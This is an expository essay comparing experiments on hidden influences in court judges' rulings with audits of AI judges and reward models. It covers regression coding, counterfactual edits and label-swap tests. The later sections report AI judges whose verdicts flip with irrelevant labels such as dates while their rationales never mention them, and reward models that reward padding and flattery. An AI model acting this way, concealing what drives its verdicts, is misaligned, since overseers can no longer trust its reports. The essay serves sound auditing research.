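Ideology coding needs only votes and some outside information, so it carries over easily to AI judges, including scalar reward models that write no reasons at all. A researcher collects a few thousand verdicts and codes both answers in each pair for traits the AI judge might favor, such as length, warmth, hedging or political slant. A regression then estimates how far each trait shifts the odds of winning:

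P(A beats B) = σ( c + b₁ × difference in trait 1 + b₂ × difference in trait 2 + … )

σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model, and c measures any preference for the answer shown first. If c is zero and the coefficient for length is 0.4 per hundred words, an answer that is 200 words longer than its rival but otherwise equal wins about 69% of the time.

That result alone doesn't show a hidden leaning, because longer answers may be more complete and the AI judge may be following instructions to reward completeness. The researcher adds the AI judge's scores on its stated criteria to the regression. If length still predicts the verdicts, the stated criteria don't fully account for them.

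An AI judge may still be biased even if length stops predicting its verdict. In the earlier kettle example, an "expert" label led the judge to praise answer B's detail. The label would probably raise B's score for detail too, so a regression that holds this score fixed would show no effect from the label. Scores from human annotators would be a safer control, but more expensive.

### How much the stated criteria explain

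In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured schematic adherence, their term for how closely AI judges' overall verdicts follow their own scores on individual criteria. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. Each judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion should count, and then gave an overall verdict on a five-step scale.

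The researchers ran two regressions of the overall verdicts on the five scores. The first gave each criterion a fixed weight. The second added squared terms and interactions, to allow for an AI judge that, for example, gives style more weight when an answer is correct. The table shows the share of the variation in verdicts that each regression explained.

| AI judge | Fixed weights | With squares and interactions |
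|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52% | 55% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning on | 46% | 48% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning off | 37–38% | 39–40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning on | 26% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning off | 7–10% | 10–13% |

The more flexible version added only 2 to 4 percentage points, so the unexplained variation probably doesn't come from a complicated way of combining the same five scores. Both models that could reason before answering followed their scores more closely when they did.

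The source of the unexplained part is less clear. Feuer and colleagues mostly describe it as noise, while *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) takes the same figures as a measure of "implicit bias". The regression can't distinguish between these, because an AI judge that often chooses at random and one that secretly follows length could leave the same share unexplained. Running each pair several times would help, since only the random choices would change between runs. Some of the gap may also come from the software, which recorded "no preference" when it failed to extract a verdict from the output. The percentages come from old models on one benchmark, so they may not hold for current AI judges.

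A high share would not be conclusive either, because an AI judge may form an overall impression and then fill in the criteria scores to match. If it did this perfectly, its scores would explain 100% of its verdicts without having produced any of them. Scores from such a judge would be expected to correlate strongly with each other, and for most pairs of criteria the rank correlation was above 0.93. Correlations this high also give a regression little chance of separating the effect of correctness from that of style.

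Checks on the logic of a rationale have the same weakness. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes a prompt for a second model to check whether an AI judge's explanation supports its verdict. The second model marks an explanation as inconsistent if it contradicts the verdict or is too vague to justify it. This catches careless rationales, but a well-argued rationale would pass even if something else drove the verdict.

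### Leakage from judgment texts

A researcher could also try to predict verdicts from the rationales themselves, and would almost always succeed, because the winner is already clear from a rationale that calls A thin and B thorough. In machine learning this is called leakage, meaning information about the answer has got into the data used to predict it.

Research on courts has had this problem on a large scale. The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have violated people's rights, and its published judgments contain the facts, the legal reasoning and the outcome. *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions* (2019) used these judgments to train programs to "predict" whether the Court had found a violation. Many other projects did something similar for various courts. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan,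 2024) discusses a review by Medvedeva and McBride of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 of them did, and most of the others used text from the final judgment. The programs that made real predictions were much less accurate.

Deleting the outcome and the legal reasoning removes the obvious clues to who won, but the facts section can still contain subtler ones. The Court publishes its account of the facts together with its decision, and whoever finalizes that account may know which side won. Jerome Frank similarly complained that trial judges could choose facts to support their outcomes.

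Even without leakage, a program can predict outcomes from passages that lawyers would not consider good reasons. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier on European Court of Human Rights cases and used two methods to extract the passages behind its predictions. They then tested whether the classifier stayed confident when given only those passages and became less confident without them. The passages did well on these tests but differed substantially from the ones legal experts considered important, though the expert comparison covered only ten cases. The project also found that only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labeled as non-violations in an earlier dataset were labeled correctly, which shows that outcome labels can be unreliable.

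For AI judges, the remedy is to use only predictors that could have been measured before the verdict. Answer length qualifies, and so does tone if the person or program coding it doesn't know which answer won. A coder who knows may find the winner clearer. The AI judge's own criterion scores are more doubtful because it writes them in the same output as its verdict.

### Political slant and other values

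The closest parallel to ideology coding is testing whether reward models prefer one side's political statements. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) gave left-leaning and right-leaning statements to three open reward models, and all three scored the left-leaning ones higher. The researchers then trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, after removing the political content they found in the training data. In 11 of 12 cases, these models also favored the left-leaning statements. The statements may have differed in style or factual accuracy as well as politics, so the result doesn't show that the models respond to politics itself.

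It is also unclear whether a single left-right score means much for a language model. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews many studies and concludes that most leading models lean left, though some lean right on particular topics. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested whether such a leaning predicts concrete choices. On a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions, 66 models agreed most with politicians on the left, and agreement fell for those further right (average correlation −0.77). Nine leading models then voted on 48 real Swiss referenda, and their questionnaire answers didn't predict their votes. Two of them rejected 83% to 94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones, which looks more like caution about change than ideology.

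Editorial scores became accepted in the study of courts because they predicted justices' votes. No left-right score for language models has a comparable record. Barmettler had models vote on policies rather than grade answers, but a questionnaire score that fails to predict a model's votes is not a promising way to predict its verdicts as a judge.

Another problem arises if an AI judge codes the answers for slant, because its scores may themselves be skewed. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three AI judges rated control answers on a scale where positive numbers mean left-leaning. Their average scores were 50.1 for the left-leaning answer, −62.3 for the right-leaning one and 15.5 for the balanced one. A constant error would do little harm in a regression that uses the difference between two answers' scores, because subtraction removes it. But the balanced answer scored 35 points from the left-leaning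 answer and 78 from the right-leaning one. Unless the right-leaning answer really was twice as extreme, the scale stretches one side, and subtraction doesn't correct for that. The three judges agreed closely with one another, but they could share the same error.

Research on broader values has produced firmer evidence. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading scalar reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and some on Google's Gemma. They used 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. They compared the rankings of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", and with communion, such as "friends". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models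 did and communion words lower, with differences of 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models.

The same difference appears in the Llama and Gemma language models before anyone turns them into reward models. To find the words on which two language models differ most, Christian and colleagues take the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the models give each word, then multiply it by the average of the two probabilities. Without the multiplication, the measure would favor words that neither model would ever write. A word with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a log ratio of 6.9, higher than almost any ordinary word, but the multiplication reduces its score to practically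 zero. A word with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 scores 0.25 × 1.39, or about 0.35. By this measure, "Freedom" was the word that most distinguished a small Llama model from a small Gemma one, and "Love" was close to the opposite extreme. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that they compared.

The researchers also trained their own reward models on both families with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted. Because they chose the family for each reward model, they can say that the family caused the difference. People who study courts can't run this kind of experiment, because they can't assign a judge's politics. It is harder to infer from scores for single words how much the family matters for answers of several paragraphs, where many other traits also affect the score.

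### Adding and removing a trait

Most traits can't be isolated by scoring single words, and in full answers they tend to occur together. A regression may find that answers with numbered steps win more often, when the real reason is that better models write more numbered steps. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, address this by editing the answers. They study three scalar reward models and train a separate language model, the explainer, to propose reasons for their scores. The test has four steps:

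1. The explainer reads a question and two answers, knowing which one the reward model scored higher, and proposes traits that might account for the difference.
2. Another language model looks for phrases that show each trait. It discards the trait unless it is clearly stronger in the higher-scored answer.
3. An editing model adds the trait to the lower-scored answer and removes it from the higher-scored one, changing as little else as possible.
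4. The reward model scores the edited answers. The trait passes if the first score goes up and the second goes down.

One question in the tests was "Why can cattle fly?", and one proposed trait was answering directly before giving context. When the editing model put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of the weaker answer, its score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. When it moved the stronger answer's direct statement to the end, the score fell from 7.06 to 5.75.

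Comparing an answer's score before and after an edit tests causation, not just correlation, because the two versions are almost the same. They answer the same question with the same facts and mistakes, and the same reward model scores both, so any change in score must come from the edit. A regression compares different answers and relies on the researcher having coded everything else that matters.

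He and colleagues tested the explainer on 300 new pairs, with three proposed traits for each. For one combination of explainer and reward model, a separate model that knew only the trait and the two answers could pick the higher-scored answer 92% of the time, but only 48% of the traits passed both edits. The 92% involves leakage, because the explainer knew which answer had won when it described the trait. The explainer could not pass the editing test just by knowing the winner, although some traits may have failed because the edits were poor.

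The explainer also learns from these tests. It first learns to imitate GPT-4o's explanations from 4,825 examples, then trains on another 4,000 pairs to prefer traits that passed both edits over traits that didn't. In the combination above, the second stage raised the share of traits that passed from 32% to 48%. Traits proposed by GPT-4o passed 36% of the time, and those from an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes passed 21% of the time. Across all nine combinations of explainer and reward model, the trained explainers' pass rates ranged from 38% to 48%.

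Passing is still fairly weak evidence about any single trait, because a change of any size counts. In another example, deleting a closing offer to give a more precise answer lowered the score from 4.63 to 4.31, which counts as much as the jump of nearly three points for the cattle answer. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of traits would pass both tests.

An edit can also change more than the intended trait. The weaker cattle answer contained a garbled remark about cattle having wings. The new opening made the answer more direct but also clearly correct, and either change could have raised the score. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which uses similar edits to train reward models, acknowledges that it isn't possible to edit one trait of a text perfectly and that other traits may shift too. In one of its examples,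 the version with improved accuracy is also expanded. An earlier method by David Reber and co-workers reduces one source of error by rewriting the answer a second time to restore the trait and comparing the two rewrites, so that both texts carry the incidental changes the editing model tends to make.

Srivastava and colleagues also pair two answers with a question that neither addresses, and train the reward model to score them equally. Such pairs could also be used to measure hidden leanings. If a reward model consistently scores one of two equally irrelevant answers higher, something other than how well they answer the question must be affecting its scores. Researchers could detect this influence without guessing in advance what it is.

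He and colleagues use their explainer to recover the unstated general principles a reward model follows. For RM-Mistral-7B, they collected the traits proposed for 100 pairs, grouped similar ones and found 15 recurring preferences. Some are sensible, such as answering directly and correcting false premises. Others have less to do with quality, such as friendly rapport, a stated confidence percentage and extra length that adds little information. These preferences are best read as hypotheses, since more than half of the explainer's proposals for this reward model failed the editing test.

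A stricter search kept only traits that passed both edits in cases where the reward model disagreed with human annotators. Six remained: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details, straying into related topics, assertive phrasing and precise-sounding uncertainty. To reduce these biases, He and colleagues wrote the traits into losing answers and trained the reward model to keep preferring the winners. RM-Mistral-7B's score on a test of resistance to such biases rose from 70.2 to 78.7, but most of that gain came from more training, since the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2. On a second bias test, the targeted data raised the score from 69.0 to 74.5, while ordinary data raised it only to 70.1. The advantage of the targeted data suggests that the six traits did influence how the reward model scored answers.

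The three reward models in this study write no rationales, so the traits could not be compared with stated reasons. The same edits would work on an AI judge that writes rationales, but its verdicts vary between runs, so the researcher would need to compare win rates over many runs.

### Choosing the cases

In some respects, AI judges are much easier to study than courts. Researchers who study the Supreme Court see only the unusual cases that reach it. An AI judge will grade any pair, including easy ones, and researchers can draw the pairs from the same prompts developers use in training. The number of cases is also practically unlimited. The 2002 forecasting contest covered 68 cases, and at that sample size, an estimated win rate of 50% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error is half a point, so researchers can detect leanings that would be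 too small to detect in a court's record.

However, the researcher has to decide which traits to look for. Studies of the Supreme Court could begin with a left-right scale already used to describe justices. Someone who codes AI verdicts only for length and tone will not discover a preference for quoted statistics. The explainer in *RewardExplainer* eases this problem by proposing traits in its own words, but it can only find traits that a language model would propose.

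An AI judge is also less well defined than a justice. A justice has one voting record, which can drift over a career, as the Martin-Quinn scores show. An AI judge is a model combined with a prompt and a rating scale, and changing any of these can change its leanings. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models with various prompts and scales. When the models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, changing the rating scale alone shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points. When they marked 600 answers as correct or incorrect, a more detailed prompt lowered their leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by as much as 56.1 points. Overall accuracy rarely changed much, so a developer who monitored only accuracy could alter an AI judge's leanings without noticing.

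## What happens when court judges get the same case with one fact changed?

Researchers can edit one trait of an answer and have a reward model score it again, but they can't rerun a trial with a more likable defendant. Instead, they can write their own case in two versions that differ in one detail, called a counterfactual case pair. They give each version to a different group of court judges, because a judge who saw both would guess the purpose of the study.

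Judges are randomly assigned one version of the case, so the two groups should be alike on average, and any difference between their verdicts beyond what chance would produce comes from the changed fact. Studies that code judges' votes have no such random assignment. In real courts, likable defendants may also have better lawyers or face weaker evidence, so a correlation between likability and acquittal is weak evidence that likability affects verdicts. *‘Ideology’ or ‘Situation Sense’?*, an experiment with 253 sitting judges, lists the use of nonexperimental methods as one of the two main limitations of research on judges' politics.

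Suppose 100 judges could hear an appeal against a conviction. Fifty would uphold the conviction whether or not they liked the defendant, 20 would overturn it either way, and 30 would uphold it only if they disliked him. Then 80% uphold the conviction when the defendant is unlikable and 50% when he is likable. The 30-point gap is the share of judges whose verdict depends on the defendant, if no judge reacts the opposite way. But each judge sees only one version, so the researcher can't tell which judges are among the 30. The experiment can show that judges as a group leave something out of their written reasons, but not that any particular opinion does.

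### A war crimes appeal with two defendants

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real one at the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) later used the same case in China and describe it in detail in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*. The real defendant, Momčilo Perišić, was Yugoslavia's highest-ranking general for much of the Bosnian War. He organized arms and personnel for the Bosnian Serb army, which he knew was committing war crimes. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting those crimes. In 2013 the appeals chamber overturned the conviction, holding that aid must be "specifically directed" at the crimes and that his had gone to the army's general war effort.

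For the experiment, the researchers changed the names and wrote short briefs for each side. Both sides accepted that the general had not aimed his aid at the crimes, so the only legal question in the appeal was whether aiding and abetting requires specific direction. The researchers varied two things independently, making four versions of the case.

One difference was the precedent the judges received. Some received *Vasiljević*, an earlier ruling that helped the defendant because it included specific direction in its definition of aiding and abetting. Others received *Šainović*, which held that the law does not require specific direction. Both precedents were weak enough that a judge could find a respectable reason to set either one aside. The definition in *Vasiljević* was a remark that the court did not need in order to decide that case, and *Šainović* concerned an officer in the same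 organization as the perpetrators.

The researchers also varied the defendant, who was either Borislav Vuković, an unsympathetic Serb, or Ante Horvat, a sympathetic Croat. The two differed in nationality, biography and attitude, none of which bears on the point of law.

Spamann and Klöhn found that the 32 judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction at a rate 45 percentage points higher than the other defendant's. They found no detectable effect of the precedent, although law professors who answered a survey had predicted that it would have more effect than the defendant. None of the judges mentioned the defendant's characteristics in their written reasons. They wrote about policy and law, including the precedent, which they often claimed to follow.

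The two versions differ in more than one fact. Vuković supplied a Serb army and Horvat a Croat one, so switching between them also changed whose soldiers committed the crimes. We can't tell from the experiment whether nationality, biography or attitude made the difference. This matters less for testing whether judges disclose what influenced them, because they mentioned none of these factors.

The precedent may also have been too obscure to influence anyone, but a later comparison makes this unlikely. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite US law schools on the same kind of case. The students' decisions followed the law and not their sympathies, while the judges' decisions did the reverse. So readers who were disposed to use the precedent could do so. (Other researchers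 have since given the war crimes case to GPT-4o, a language model.)

### What 32 judges can establish

A gap of 45 points would arise less than 1% of the time if the defendant made no difference, so chance is a poor explanation for the whole of it. The size of the effect is much less certain. Suppose that 16 judges saw each defendant and that they upheld the conviction 85% and 40% of the time. The standard error of the gap is then

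√(0.85 × 0.15/16 + 0.40 × 0.60/16) ≈ 0.15

or 15 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, from 15 points to 75. At the bottom of that range, sympathy changes about one verdict in seven, and at the top it changes three in four.

The failure to find an effect of precedent is even weaker evidence. With two groups of 16, a gap normally has to reach about 34 percentage points to count as statistically significant. If precedent changed 20% of verdicts, an experiment of this size would miss the effect about 80% of the time. Precedent and sympathy could both have moderate effects of equal size and still produce these data.

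Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. If the true effect of sympathy were 20 points, a result from a sample of 32 would be significant only if the measured effect were 34 points or more. Even a careful repetition would therefore probably find an effect smaller than 45 points.

### Later experiments on sympathy

*Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) gave the war crimes case to 299 judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States, and added a third precedent that strongly favored the defendant. Judges also chose a prison sentence after seeing a short, medium or long one as an anchor, which may pull their choice toward it. The precedent's effect was barely detectable, and the researchers estimated it was smaller than the effects of the defendant's irrelevant traits and of the anchor.

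The estimated effect of sympathy therefore remained larger than that of precedent. This does not confirm that sympathy had a large effect, because the effect of precedent was barely detectable. The Chinese part of the project gives some idea of the size of the sympathy effect. Liu and colleagues report that 87% of judges upheld the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant and 64% upheld that of the sympathetic one. If sympathy made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. Much of the gap came from the ten judges who received the strong precedent. Among the 38 who received one of the two weak precedents, as the US judges had, the rates were 89% and 79%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

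A different case produced no sympathy effect. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They preregistered the study, committing to a plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out a lucky result afterwards. The accident had links to more than one state, so the judges first had to decide which state's law applied. The traditional rule selects the state where the accident happened, while the modern standard leaves more to the judge's discretion by selecting the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann varied the state whose court heard the case, the places of the accident and of the parties' common home, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was the sympathetic party.

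They found no evidence that sympathy affected the decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did. The sample is nearly twice the size of the original but still small. If about 30 judges saw each version and their votes were fairly evenly split, the margin of error is around 25 points, so an estimate near zero would rule out a gap of 45 points but not one of 15. The cases also differ in ways that could matter. Few people feel as strongly about either party to a car accident as they do about a general whose aid reached war criminals, and American judges know accident law much better than the law of an international tribunal.

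The accident case also shows a weakness of counterfactual case pairs. Klerman and Spamann reported in the 2021 version of their paper that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. In a later summary, Spamann and Klerman (2023) describe some bias in favor of plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard. Swapping which party is sympathetic can't reveal this bias, because a judge who wants every injured person to receive full compensation will award it in both versions. The researchers could detect it only because they could compare the awards with what the law seemed to require.

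Other experiments besides the war crimes case also support a sympathy effect. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) ran experiments with actual judges for *Heart Versus Head*, on subjects from illegal immigration to credit card debt, and concluded that judges apparently can't put aside their feelings about litigants. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) review a wide range of experiments and field studies in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* in which factors outside the law influenced judges. It is reasonable to believe that sympathy sometimes changes verdicts, but the 45-point difference is a poor guide to how often it does.

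The weak effect of law is a more consistent finding. Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, call the effect "puzzlingly weak" in the few experiments that test it directly. They also warn against using studies of bias to infer that law has a weak effect. If sympathy explains 10% of the variation in verdicts, the other 90% could come from legal reasoning, other biases or both. Two judges who read the same ambiguous precedent differently may each be following the law as they understand it.

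### How judges support a biased result

These comparisons don't explain how a judge influenced by sympathy can still write a respectable opinion. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, studied this in experiments with serving Chinese judges. They first confirmed that factors outside the law could influence the judges' decisions, then examined the reasons the judges gave. The judges interpreted legal standards and concepts strategically, adjusted their view of whether a law applied, and drew different conclusions from the facts. They also inferred or denied that an act had caused the harm, or that the person responsible could have foreseen it.

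These techniques work because legal concepts leave room for judgment. Suppose a shopkeeper leaves a ladder in an alley and a child falls from it. A judge can write that any adult would have foreseen the accident, or that nobody could expect a child to be there. Both are ordinary legal reasons, so neither would look suspicious in a single opinion. But if judges find the accident foreseeable much more often when the shopkeeper is rude, and nothing else has changed, the rudeness has affected the stated reason as well as the verdict. An auditor can detect this only by comparing opinions from both versions of the case.

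The written reasons from the Chinese war crimes experiment include passages that look like these techniques. One judge accepted that the law requires specific direction, then defined it as giving material help while knowing of the crime. That definition made the defendant guilty, although both sides had agreed that he did not aim his aid at the crimes. Another judge contradicted the agreed facts by writing that he did aim his aid at the crimes. Neither passage proves bias, since either judge might have written the same about the other defendant. Liu and colleagues suggest that some of the stranger reasons could be deliberate attempts to reach a desired result, but the judges may have misunderstood the case.

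Sympathy may lead a judge to find the harm unforeseeable, and that finding may then settle the verdict, as happened with the expert label in the kettle example. Alternatively, sympathy may settle the verdict first, and the judge then finds a reason for it. Swapping the defendant produces the same results either way. Research described by Bar-Ilan University offers some support for the first account. Sympathy for litigants affected how judges interpreted the law, but the bias shrank significantly when judges were told to follow the plain meaning of the text. If judges could always find another argument for a result they had already chosen, restricting one kind of argument should have made little difference. Experiments that make judges write their reasons before deciding, such as those in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018), test the role of writing more directly.

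### Precedent that Chinese judges did not cite

Judges can also leave a respectable influence out of their written reasons. China's Supreme People's Court forbids courts from citing earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, except for a small set of officially edited "Guiding Cases". In surveys, most Chinese judges say that precedent plays little or no role in their work. Liu and colleagues tested this claim with 48 judges from Zhejiang Province, most of whom they recruited at a training course in academic writing.

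Their third precedent was the real ruling that acquitted Perišić. They disguised it as an earlier case about a Bosnian officer named Bešić, who had done the same things for a different armed group. A judge who followed it would have to acquit. The table shows how many judges upheld the conviction instead.

| Precedent | Unsympathetic defendant | Sympathetic defendant | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|
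| Weak, against the defendant | 9 of 10 | 9 of 11 | 86% |
| Weak, for the defendant | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 82% |
| Strong, for the defendant | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 40% |

The two weak precedents produced almost identical results, much as in the US experiment. The strong one reduced the rate by more than 40 points. If all three precedents had the same effect, differences this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The researchers had expected a larger effect, with the strong precedent settling nearly every case.

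Only 14 of the 48 judges mentioned the precedent in their reasons. Eight of them said they followed it and six declined to. Among the 34 who didn't mention it, judges who received the strong precedent still convicted far less often. This is suggestive but not clean experimental evidence, because whether a judge mentioned the precedent may have depended on which one the judge received. Leaving out those who mentioned it could therefore make the remaining groups differ in other ways.

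The computer also recorded what the judges read. They spent an average of 2.9 minutes on the precedent and 0.8 minutes on the statute, and about two-thirds opened the precedent first or never opened the statute. The precedents were about three times as long as the statute, but nobody had time to read either document in full, so the judges had to choose what to read. The reading times show that they paid attention to the precedent, but don't show whether it changed their minds.

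The main weakness is that only ten judges received the strong precedent. When Liu and colleagues exclude seven judges whose reasons did not fit the law or the facts, the rate under the strong precedent rises to 50%, and chance alone would produce differences among the three precedents as large as the remaining ones about 10% of the time. The experiment was part of the seven-country project, where precedent had a barely detectable effect overall. If precedent had no effect anywhere, the chance that at least one of seven independent national samples would show a difference as striking as China's is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%. Precedent may matter more to Chinese judges than to others, or the difference in this sample may be due to chance.

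### Whether silence is a misreport

Defenders of the judges can reply that an opinion is meant to justify a ruling, and that professional rules determine which reasons count. US federal judges swear to do justice "without respect to persons". A judge who believes a defendant's character is irrelevant to a point of law will leave it out of the opinion. Readers who know this convention will not take the omission as a claim that the defendant's character had no influence on the judge.

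This defence works well for the Chinese judges. Chinese lawyers know that courts don't cite ordinary precedents, but many still research earlier cases and show them to judges. A judge can adopt an earlier court's reasoning without naming the case, and the reasoning may be sound. French courts are allowed to cite precedents but rarely do, although precedent plays a large part in French law. Liu and colleagues point out, however, that when courts follow precedent without citing it, it takes specialist lawyers to recognize the pattern, which puts poorer litigants at a disadvantage.

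The convention explains why judges don't mention sympathy, but it is a much weaker defence of that omission, because the rule forbids the influence itself and not just its mention. The losing side is entitled to assume that the defendant's personality played no part. If it did, an opinion that omits this leaves them with a false belief about what the oath is supposed to guarantee.

Besides leaving out reasons, some opinions make or imply claims about how the judge decided. Wistrich and colleagues quote an Ohio appellate judge who expressed deep sadness about a death, then wrote that a judge must not let such feelings influence the application of the law. That describes how judges ought to decide, but readers will naturally take it to describe how this judge did. The American judges who said they followed the precedent in the war crimes case also made a claim about their decisions that could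 be false. The experiment doesn't show that any particular judge's claim was false, since a few may have followed the precedent while others resisted it. But a rule about which reasons to include in an opinion doesn't justify naming one that had no effect.

A judge may also be sincerely mistaken about what drove a verdict. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that judges can't use reason to control the influence of feelings they are unaware of, and they can't report those feelings either. Most judges deny that feelings affect their decisions, and many of them probably believe it. William Brennan was a rare exception among the justices. In a 1988 article, he credited his opinion in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 case about ending welfare payments, partly to empathy for the people who might lose them. A judge's sincerity matters in deciding whether to blame them, but if the written reasons omit a factor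 that changed the verdict, readers still don't learn about it.

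## Do AI judges admit what sways them?

Each court judge in these experiments can see only one version of a case. An AI judge keeps no memory between requests, so a researcher can show it both versions, check whether the altered detail changes its verdict, and read both rationales for any mention of that detail.

### Swapping the labels

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories. The detail they changed was a label, which they made up. The test has four steps:

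1. The AI judge receives a question and two answers, followed by a sentence about each answer, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)."
2. It gives the number of the better answer and then a brief reason.
3. The researchers swap the labels, leave the answers where they are, and ask again.
4. They compare the two verdicts and check whether the reasons mention the labels.

In an invented example, an AI judge compares two answers to the question of why onions make people cry. Response 1 explains in everyday words that cutting an onion releases an irritating gas. Response 2 also names the gas and the enzyme that produces it.

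| | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| Label on response 1 | Written recently (in 2025) | Written a long time ago (in 1950) |
| Label on response 2 | Written a long time ago (in 1950) | Written recently (in 2025) |
| Verdict | Response 1 | Response 2 |
| Reason | Explains the cause in plain, accessible language | Gives a more precise and complete account |

Only the labels differ between the two requests, so the labels must have changed the verdict, unless it would have changed on a rerun anyway. Both of the judge's stated reasons are true of the answers it praises. Someone who read only one of these reasons would have no cause to ask about dates.

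Marioriyad and colleagues describe the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped, but they calculate how often the AI judge picks response 1 under one labeling minus how often it does so under the other. GPT-4o picked response 1 in 72 of the 100 factual pairs when that response had the 2025 label, and in 42 when it had the 1950 label. The verdict shift rate is therefore 30 points, which means at least 30 verdicts changed. The true number could be as high as 86, because changes toward the older label cancel out changes toward the newer one.

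The difference is still the better measure of a leaning, because random changes in verdict go in both directions and mostly cancel out. It also removes most of the effect of any preference for the answer listed first, because the answers stay in the same order.

The cue acknowledgment rate, the share of rationales that mention the label, was exactly zero for both models with every label. The rationales instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

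An acknowledgment rate of zero is easy to interpret, but a higher rate is harder because it doesn't show whether the AI judge mentions a label in the cases where the label decided the verdict. Suppose a label decides the verdict in 30 of 100 pairs. A judge that mentions the label in exactly those 30 pairs has a rate of 30%, but so does a judge that mentions it only in 30 of the other 70.

### Six models and six kinds of label

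Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six models and six kinds of label. The labels gave the source of an answer (an expert, a human, a language model or unknown), its date, or the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. The test again used 100 factual pairs and 100 story pairs. GPT-4o's results for date labels are identical in the two papers, so they should count as one finding.

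The table gives some of the results for dates. A positive shift means that verdicts moved toward the answer with the 2025 label.

| AI judge | Task | Verdict shift (points) | Rationales that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Factual answers | 37 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Factual answers | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
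| GPT-4o | Stories | 16 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Stories | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | 29 | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 71 | 0% |

In the most striking result, at least 71 of Claude 3 Haiku's 100 story verdicts changed when the dates were swapped, yet none of its rationales mentioned a date. The prompt asked for only a brief reason, so the rationales could be expected to omit minor influences, but the dates decided most of the verdicts.

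Acknowledging the label did not remove the bias. On factual answers, Gemma and Qwen mentioned the date in about half of their rationales, but their verdicts moved about as far as those of GPT-4o and Llama, which never mentioned it. A person who reads Qwen's rationales might notice the bias and correct for it, but a training pipeline that uses only the verdict gets no benefit from the disclosure.

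Mentions are also a poor guide to which labels affected the verdicts. Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its rationales on factual answers and Gemma did so in 25%, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted their verdicts by only 3 points and 0 points, respectively. A net shift of zero could result from equal movements in opposite directions, but there is no obvious reason to expect them. An auditor who trusted Qwen's rationales would conclude that ethnicity influenced it almost as much as dates did. Qwen may tend to describe whatever labels it receives with a factual question, whether or not they affect its choice.

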